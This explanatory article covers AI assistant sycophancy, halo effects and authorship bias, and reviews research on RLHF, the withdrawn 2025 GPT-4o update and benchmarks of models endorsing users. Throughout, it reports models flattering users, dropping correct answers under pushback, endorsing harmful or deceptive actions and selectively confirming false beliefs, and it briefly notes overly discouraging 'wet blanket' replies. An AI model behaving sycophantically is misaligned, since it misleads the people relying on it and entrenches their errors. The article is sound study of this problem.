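# How AI assistants shape human judgment: sycophancy, halo effects and authorship bias

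## In what ways can an AI assistant shape a person's judgment?

A large language model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers train the underlying model on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then train it further to give replies that people find useful. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

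People often bring AI assistants work that calls for judgment. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified nearly 80% of conversations as practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Users ask for advice or information in 49% of messages and ask the model to carry out a task in another 40%, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of the same research. Some of the questions are serious. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that Americans use chatbots to help diagnose their own illnesses, and that nearly all who consult one about health find the information helpful. But an answer that feels helpful can still be wrong, and the person who needed to ask often lacks the knowledge to notice.

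### Three influences on one project plan

Suppose a manager has drafted a plan to move her company's customer records to a new database. She could move them all at once or in stages. She tells an AI assistant that she prefers to move them all at once and asks it to assess the plan.

The reply calls the manager's plan for a single switch a sound choice and doesn't mention the risk of losing records on the way. If she had favoured switching in stages, the same assistant would have praised that instead. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. The sign of it is a verdict that changes with the user's preference while the facts stay the same. Approval alone is not enough evidence, since the plan may be good. Researchers call it social sycophancy when the assistant affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image ("you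 have clearly thought hard about this") rather than a claim that someone could check. An assistant's stance is what it says on the matter, and its demeanour is how warmly or flatteringly it says it. The two are separate, so an assistant can kindly tell the manager that her plan will fail.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) documents that, besides being sycophantic, models can steer advice toward their own opinions. The experimenters first make a model choose between two opposing positions, then present the same question as a decision the user faces and compare the model's advice with its original choice. A model with a fixed opinion would push users on both sides in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic model would confirm what each side already thought and could drive them further apart.

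The reply to the manager also contains a neat table of costs and is written in confident, faultless prose. She takes the polish as a sign that the totals are right and copies them into her budget without adding up the figures. This is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality, such as fluency or warmth, raises a person's judgment of another, such as accuracy. The figures may well be correct, but she has relied on their presentation instead of checking them.

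She then sends the finished plan to her colleagues, who like it until they learn that an AI wrote most of it. They then rate it lower, although the text is the same. Authorship bias means judging the same content differently because of who one believes produced it. Experimenters study it by varying the source label, which is what they tell participants, truthfully or not, about where a text or piece of advice came from. The label can in principle raise a judgment as well as lower it. Some reactions to the label are reasonable. Colleagues who know that assistants sometimes invent figures have a reason to doubt figures they cannot verify, but much less reason to lower their opinion of the prose.

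Sycophancy changes the assistant's answer, whereas halo effects and authorship bias arise in the reader. Those two biases would therefore remain even if the assistant were perfectly candid.

### Where the halo effect comes from

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in a 1920 article on how officers rated their subordinates. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual for recruiters, includes some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the marks for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. (A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect positive one.) Across eight judges who rated the same men, the correlation between general ability as an officer and skill at flying, a highly specialised talent, averaged 0.67. Thorndike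 thought such correlations were too high to reflect the men's actual qualities, and concluded that the raters had let their overall opinion of each man influence every separate mark.

Correlations between ratings of a person's traits cannot establish a halo effect, because good qualities might really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised this objection in *The Halo Effect* and ran an experiment to address it. They showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion. The rest saw him play a cold one who allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him, and how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and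 accent.

Most students who saw the warm version found the teacher's appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The first group split about evenly on whether his accent was appealing or irritating, while the second overwhelmingly found it irritating. When Nisbett and Wilson played the videos without sound to 34 other students, ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the versions, so the first two groups' different reactions came from what he said and not from, for example, his smiling more as the warm teacher.

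The students were unaware of this effect. Most of those asked denied that liking or disliking the teacher had affected their other ratings, and many still denied it under close questioning. Those who had seen the cold teacher even reported the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Asking users whether an assistant's manner sways them may therefore fail to reveal a halo effect.

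Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that found an effect similar to authorship bias. Male students who had the full text of an essay still gave it higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. Neither experiment shows that smooth prose makes people accept wrong numbers, because accents and essays have no correct score. Testing that requires experiments in which the advice can be wrong.

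### Measuring a change of mind

The usual method has three steps. A participant gives a first answer, sees advice, and gives a final answer. Psychologists call the arrangement a judge-advisor system, and *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits its introduction to Sniezek and Buckley. When the answers are numbers, the weight on advice expresses how far the person moved, as a fraction of the distance between her first answer and the advice:

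weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose the manager first expects the move to take 100 days. The assistant estimates 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 days between her first estimate and the assistant's, so the weight is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted 160.

People who receive advice tend to move their own estimates less than halfway toward it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. People can be wrong about how good an AI's advice is likely to be, so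 they may give it too much or too little weight.

This reluctance to adjust usually makes people's estimates less accurate. Two independent estimates often err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels part of the error. If the database move really takes 140 days, the manager's estimate of 100 is off by 40 and the assistant's 160 is off by 20, but the average of 130 is off by only 10. This benefit depends on the estimates being independent. If she mentions her 100 days when she asks, and the assistant accommodates her by answering 110, the average is 105, which is barely more accurate than her own estimate.

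The measure can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. For example, if the first answer is 100, the advice is 102 and the final answer is 110, the weight is 5. Averages can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes how a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who never compromises, but ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%.

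The formula can't measure sycophancy when an assistant repeats the manager's own estimate of 100 days, because it divides by the difference between the advice and her estimate, which is zero. She may become far more confident in a bad estimate without changing it. Studies of flattering assistants therefore have to look at confidence, or at the corrections people fail to make.

Assistants also give a lot of advice that isn't numerical. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people write plans for events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip, with a ready-made AI plan available beside the text box. They measured reliance by how similar each participant's text was to the AI's. They had also removed a key step from each AI plan, which let them see who noticed the gap. Similarity is a rougher measure than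 the weight people give to numerical advice, because two people can write the same sensible step without either copying the other.

### When influence does harm

None of these measures distinguishes good influence from bad. The manager's shift from 100 days to 130 improves the estimate if the job takes 140 days and worsens it if the job takes 90. People can distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, since they take good advice more readily, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. An experimenter needs questions with known answers to measure how well they do this.

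A person over-relies on an assistant when they accept its wrong advice, and under-relies on it when they reject its correct advice. The informative cases are those where the person and the assistant initially disagree.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
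| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified reliance on the AI |

Researchers disagree about how to count cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers and found ten that count any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Ten others use a stricter scheme that excludes cases where the person already agreed with the AI, because it is unclear whether the advice had any effect. The stricter scheme is a fairer test of whether people can spot bad advice, but it leaves out the situation that sycophancy creates, in which a user makes a mistake and the assistant endorses it.

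The same review gives some reason for caution about the experiments as a whole. In 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were novices, often crowd workers doing tasks that had little to do with their expertise. Seven papers used a simulated AI. Most of the tasks had one correct answer, which is seldom true of a project plan.

Besides reliance, an AI assistant can affect calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches her accuracy. Of all the forecasts a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence, about 80% come true. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* reports that taking advice tends to raise both accuracy and confidence. The two need not rise by the same amount. If advice lifts a group's accuracy from 60% to 70% and its average confidence from 65% to 90%, the group gets more answers right, but its excess confidence grows from 5 percentage points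 to 20, and its members will probably check less than they should.

### Compared with what, and how much?

Every claim that an assistant changed someone's judgment depends on a comparison with other people, who may have used no AI, a neutral AI or an AI that disagreed with them. Suppose managers rate their confidence in their own plans out of 100, and the averages are 80 after a flattering assistant, 75 after a neutral one, 74 with no assistant and 60 after a critical one. The effect of flattery is then 5, 6 or 20 points, depending on the comparison. The 20-point difference is the hardest to interpret because most of it comes from criticism lowering confidence.

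In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking with an AI advisor, after talking with a human advisor, or without any advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups, which makes it more likely that neither kind of advisor had much effect on how much people gave. Without the group that received no advice, the result could have suggested that AI and human advisors were equally persuasive.

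Colombatto and her co-authors let participants in their first study choose whether to see the AI's plan. Those who asked for it already had less confidence in themselves, which could explain any later difference between them and those who didn't ask. In their second study, they assigned the advice at random, which allows a conclusion about cause.

Experiments measure outcomes on different scales, such as days or seven-point ratings, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size. The most common one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, students who watched the warm video rated the instructor's likability at 5.48, and those who watched the cold video rated it at 3.18, a gap of 2.30 points. The test statistics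 imply a standard deviation of about 1.45 if the groups were equal in size, so d is roughly 1.6. That figure shows only that the two videos worked as intended. The halo effect appears in the ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, for which d is about 0.9, 0.75 and 0.7.

By a common convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of one group is above 58% of the other group when d is 0.2, and above 79% when d is 0.8. The labels describe only the size of an effect, so a small effect on how people interpret their own symptoms could matter more than a large effect on how they feel about an accent.

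## Why do assistants agree with their users, and how often?

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim, such as a user's remark that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An assistant may agree even when it can identify the claim as false. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues gave models plainly wrong addition statements. The models rejected the statements when the user expressed no opinion, but accepted them when the user claimed to agree with them.

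An assistant may also abandon a correct answer when the user questions it. For example, it says that 17 × 6 is 102, the user replies "Are you sure? I get 112", and it apologises and accepts 112. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known forms of sycophancy, along with judging work by what the user seems to want. For instance, an assistant praises a poem when the user says she is proud of it, but criticises the same poem when she says she dislikes it.

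The fourth form is social sycophancy, where the assistant affirms what the user has done. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, quote a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it was not, and credited the user with "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. An assistant can have a similar effect without stating anything false, by withholding an objection and saying only that the decision is the user's and that any choice is valid.

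Researchers can test the first three forms fairly cleanly by checking the reply against a known answer, or changing the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the verdict changes with it. Questions about a person's conduct have no known answer to check against, so most tests of social sycophancy compare the assistant's reply with what other people said about the same case.

### How ratings come to reward agreement

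The usual explanation starts with a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and give any reply a score. They then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the raters even slightly favor replies that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement higher, and training on those scores then makes the assistant agree more.

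In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. They took pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful one, described each pair by 23 features, and estimated how much each feature predicted the choice. Other things being equal, a reply that matched the user's beliefs and biases was more likely to be chosen, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. But people also favored truthful replies, so training on these choices would both encourage and discourage sycophancy.

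Later work suggests that people do prefer agreeable replies, but only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, graded how agreeable each reply was in three datasets of human choices between replies. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points, and the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws its raters from five countries.

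A modest preference among raters can still become a strong habit in the assistant. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, training changes the odds of an agreeable reply like this:

odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds of preferring the agreeable reply)^(1/β)

Here β sets how heavily the developers penalise the assistant for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Excluding ties, raters in the Anthropic data preferred the more agreeable reply at odds of about 1.43 to 1. If β is 0.2 and the assistant starts out agreeing half the time (odds of 1 to 1), the new odds are 1.43 to the fifth power, or about 6 to 1, so it now agrees roughly 86% of the time. This assumes that the two replies differ in nothing else that raters care about, which is seldom true.

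According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are more common among the high-scoring replies than among all the replies the model would have written before training. Where honest replies dominate the high scores, the same training should reduce sycophancy.

When the user is wrong, raters' preferences vary between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made invalid claims about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Much of the overall gap came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was the proper response. A model could still learn from such cases to agree whether or not the user is right. The evidence fits a weaker version of the usual explanation, in which training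 on human ratings can make models sycophantic, but how much depends on who the raters are and what developers ask of them.

Human ratings are not the only possible source of sycophancy. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM-8B, a Google model trained to follow instructions using worked examples and no ranking of rival replies, repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model. Developers now also use AI judges to score replies against written criteria. The Meta researchers chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model against criteria that either stressed or suppressed them. Stressing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, but values drawn at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

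### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy became visible to ordinary users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

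The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

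This is the closest thing to a field test of the training explanation, and the result fits that explanation. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model uses memory, and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The company's checks before release failed for a related reason. They relied partly on users' approval, which is a poor way to catch a model that has learned to seek approval. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' opinion. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

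### What happens when developers train for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training an assistant to have a warmer demeanour also changes its stance. They rewrote the AI replies in real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the warm and original versions factual and medical questions, along with questions that invited them to endorse a conspiracy theory.

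The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages. The gap widened to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief to the question, which suggests that warmth training did more than make the models less capable. The gap also grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed deference or admiration toward the model.

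Retraining alone probably did not cause the damage. Ibrahim and her co-authors retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and those versions did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which did worse on general knowledge, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

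The warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training data may have taught some agreement directly. The experiment shows that this kind of warmth reduces accuracy, but not whether a developer could avoid the loss by training for friendliness alone.

### How often models endorse what users do

The most cited measurement comes from the first study in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in *Science*. It covered 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and three sets of text:

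- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong; the researchers kept only posts where the community had blamed the writer
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document

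For the Reddit conflicts, the models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. For the other two sets they replied freely, and GPT-4o then sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to endorse it, endorsed it by implication, or were neutral. The score uses only the explicit ones:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

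On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the conflicts in which Reddit had blamed the writer, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. In an earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the rate for harmful actions ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's, with Claude at 29% and GPT-4o at 67%.

The headline result, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points, though some press accounts have read it as a ratio. Humans affirmed users' actions in 39% of the advice requests. A ratio of 1.49 would put the models at about 58%, but the earlier version lists rates between 77% and 94%. These average about 87%, which is about 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The chart in *Science* also labels each model's bar with its difference from the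 39% baseline.

These percentages describe only the replies that took a clear side. On the advice requests, 57% to 86% of AI replies, depending on the model, took no clear side, and the same was true of 68% of human replies. The researchers left these out because their annotators could not reliably tell implied endorsement from neutrality. When every reply is counted, people explicitly declined to endorse what the user had done in about 19% of their replies, compared with only 2% to 7% for the models. Rates of explicit endorsement differed less, and two of the models endorsed users about as often as people did or slightly less. Much of the gap therefore comes from the models criticizing users less often than people do.

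### Whose verdict counts?

The verdict of a Reddit crowd is a disputable standard. Its members hear one side of the story and share the norms of a mostly American forum, and the researchers treated the most popular comment as the whole community's verdict. A model that disagrees with the crowd could be flattering the writer, or it could be applying a more lenient standard to, say, family obligations. Cheng, Lee and their co-authors got similar results with verdicts from paid crowdworkers, but crowdworkers may share some of the same norms. The 0% human baseline for the conflicts also reflects how the researchers chose the posts, so the 51% figure doesn't measure how often models side with users in conflicts generally.

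ELEPHANT, a benchmark by some of the same researchers, handles the problem better. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain around others. It counts a reply as sycophantic when it protects the user's face by affirming them or avoiding a challenge. The averages for the advice requests were as follows.

| What the reply does | Models | People |
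|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing without question | 88% | 60% |

Across the advice requests and the conflicts in which Reddit blamed the writer, models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more than people did. ELEPHANT tested the same kinds of posts on a similar set of 11 models, so it is weak independent confirmation of the *Science* result. Not every behavior in the table is a fault. A lonely new parent may need validation, and vague guidance can reflect caution about advising a stranger.

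The study's best test doesn't depend on which moral norms are right. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had judged that the writer was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's point of view. Models with different moral standards might blame different people, but a model with a consistent view should not clear both. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Different moral standards can't easily explain this result. The retelling may account for part of it, since a one-sided account can omit or soften facts that make the narrator look bad.

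### Where things stand in 2026

The models in those two studies are now more than a year old. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer a more current comparison of 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and other models on the market in September 2026. They used 30 decision problems, such as how to invest a sum or how much to give away, and sent each one twice, with the user leaning one way and then the other. Another model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. Because every problem appears with both leanings, a model's preference for one option cannot explain an overall excess of supporting arguments.

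All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than those that followed, but the share of supporting arguments has shown no significant trend since 2024. The estimated change is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.766), which implies a 95% range of roughly −1.8 to +1.3 points. Rapid growth in sycophancy is therefore unlikely, at least on this measure. There is also no sign that the industry as a whole reduced it after the GPT-4o affair. Flattery and overall agreement, measured separately, also showed no significant trend. The comparison does not cover pushback or personal conflicts, where models might have changed in ways that counting arguments in a first reply would miss.

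A developer can still make its models less sycophantic from one release to the next while the average across companies stays flat. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that there are slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but it covers a problem that most sycophancy scores don't measure. A model that criticised every plan would score very well on a test that counts only endorsements.

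Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They also tested the effect of what the assistant already knows about the user, which most benchmarks leave out. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while long, neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. The profiles were synthetic, but many assistants now keep a memory of their users, and OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Tests that give a model a question without any context about the user may therefore understate how readily it agrees with a regular user.

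## How can agreement mislead a person who reasons well?

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that an agreeable assistant can make a user more confident in a false belief even when she reasons correctly from everything she sees. This can happen when she is mistaken about how the assistant chose what to show her.

In one model, the user is Bayesian: she gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. She tells the assistant which hypothesis she has in mind. An honest assistant would reply with an example from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one gives an example of what she might see if her hypothesis were true. She counts that example as independent evidence, as though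 she had come across it herself.

The manager who wants to move all her customer records at once gives a probability of 0.6 to hypothesis A, that this is safe, and 0.4 to hypothesis B, that it is risky. Her evidence is what happened at another company that moved everything at once. If A is true, 80% of such companies kept all their records, and if B is true, only 40% did. Her belief in A rises to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75 if she hears that the company kept all its records, and falls to 0.33 if she hears that it lost some.

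Now suppose that B is true. An honest assistant picks a company at random, so her belief in A has a 40% chance of ending at 0.75 and a 60% chance of ending at 0.33. On average it falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which is closer to the truth. A sycophantic assistant picks a success 80% of the time because she favors A, and her average belief in A rises to 0.67. The assistant doesn't have to invent anything, since some companies succeed even when the plan is risky.

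### Surer, but no closer to the truth

The derivation shows that users become more confident in the hypothesis they state, but the average belief across all users doesn't move toward the truth.

Suppose 100 managers all start with a belief in A of 0.6. Sixty of them tell the assistant that they favor A, and their average belief in A rises to 0.67. The other forty say they favor B, so the assistant picks examples that fit B. Their average belief in B rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and their average belief in A falls to 0.5. Both groups are now surer of what they said, but the average belief in A across all 100 is still 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

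This holds for any number of hypotheses and any kind of evidence, as long as the share of users who state each hypothesis matches the probability they give it. Write p(d) for how likely a user thinks she is to see example d. Across all users, the assistant then hands out each example exactly that often, so:

average belief in A afterwards = sum over examples of p(d) × p(A given d) = p(A)

Nothing in this formula depends on which hypothesis is true. Among users who stated a particular hypothesis h, however, the average belief in h becomes:

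p(h) × sum over examples of p(d given h)² ÷ p(d)

The sum is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever the hypotheses predict different things. For the managers who favor A, it is about 1.11, and multiplying 0.6 by it gives 0.67.

The increase is an average, and one in five of those managers will hear of a failure, which lowers their confidence to 0.33. Such setbacks matter less with more examples. After 20 examples picked to fit A, a typical manager has heard of 16 successes and 4 failures and is 99.9% sure of A. A typical manager who favored B has heard of 8 successes and 12 failures and is just as sure of B. The group has split into sixty people who are almost certain of A and forty who are almost certain of B, whichever is correct. Twenty unbiased examples would have led most of them to the correct answer.

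The assumption about who states which hypothesis is generous. If all 100 managers named A because they thought it more likely, their average confidence in A would rise to 0.67 after one example, so the group would move away from the truth when B is true.

### A test with number puzzles

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on a version of a well-known puzzle from Wason's *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. They had to discover it by proposing other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" will probably try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. This feels like a successful test, but the triple fits both rules, so she has learned nothing about which is right. Only six of the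 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

Psychologists often cite Wason's puzzle as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes a later objection that trying examples that fit a hypothesis can disprove it if the real rule is narrower. A person who suspects "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "up by two" will learn she is wrong as soon as she tries 1, 5, 9. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because his rule is broader than most people's guesses. People who proposed more triples that broke their own hypothesis tended to find the rule sooner.

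In the new version the rule was "even numbers", and an AI supplied the examples. The 557 participants were split among five conditions and rated how likely their hypothesis was to be right. Some used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions. For others, the experimenters told the AI to give examples that either confirmed the participant's hypothesis or went against it. Another group saw random triples of even numbers, which correspond to the honest sampling in the theory. Confidence changed as follows between the first round and the third.

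| Examples the participant saw | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Chosen to confirm the hypothesis | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by the default assistant | +5.4 points |
| Chosen to go against the hypothesis | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 points |

Only 5.9% of people with the default assistant found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Most participants had the wrong hypothesis, so their confidence should have fallen sharply. Instead, those who never found the rule grew 10.5 points more confident when the AI confirmed their guesses. The examples were valid, so an assistant that never makes a factual error could produce the same result.

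The confidence results support the theory better than the discovery rates do. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between confirming and disconfirming examples, so the experiment doesn't establish that an assistant that challenges people helps them find the answer. Random examples may have worked for another reason, such as making it obvious that the numbers had nothing in common except being even. Participants also dropped out at different rates in different conditions, so the groups that remained may differ in persistence and not be fully comparable.

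Batista and Griffiths also report that the default assistant was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm. For discovery rates, they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a wide margin when only 5.9% of people with the default assistant succeeded. The data are compatible with a gap of up to about 8 points. A gap of 8 points would mean that more than twice as many people succeeded with one version as with the other.

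The default assistant's responses may have had a cause other than flattery. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request for examples of it, which is often what people want. The effect on the user would be the same, but training a model to flatter less might not remove it.

### When each reply shapes the next message

A conversation adds a feedback loop. The user voices an opinion, the reply strengthens it, and she is more likely to voice it again. Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to see whether it could explain reports of people who came to hold outlandish beliefs after long chats with AI.

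Their simulated user starts out undecided between two claims, for example that vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation, and that they are dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability that follows her current belief.
2. The world produces two facts, such as headlines. Each has a 60% chance of favoring the true claim and a 40% chance of favoring the false one.
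3. The chatbot reports one fact. Usually it picks at random, but at a set rate, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if that means making something up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot picked a true fact at random.

Chandra and his co-authors ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching that certainty takes twelve more replies for the false claim than for the true one. Spirals occurred in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. When every reply is sycophantic,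 the replies contain no information about the world, and the user becomes certain of one claim or the other depending on what she happened to say early on.

False statements explain only part of this. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. The additional harm arises because a sycophantic chatbot's replies depend on what the user says.

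Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but didn't solve the problem. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot has a 40% chance of reporting a fact that supports it. A sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, and the chance that at least one of them supports the false opinion is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. So once the user favors the false opinion, most replies from a fully sycophantic chatbot will be true but will still strengthen that opinion.

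These percentages are weak evidence of how common such spirals are among real users. The simulated user never talks to a friend, reads a newspaper or asks a second chatbot, and she starts with no opinion about something most people have views on. Chandra and colleagues found that a higher initial belief in the truth made spirals rarer. Still, the simulation shows that a rational person can end up in a spiral.

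### What if the user knows the AI may be sycophantic?

Chandra and colleagues then let the user know that the chatbot may favor her opinion, but not how often. She starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. As the conversation continues, she estimates the rate from how often the replies agree with her and discounts them accordingly.

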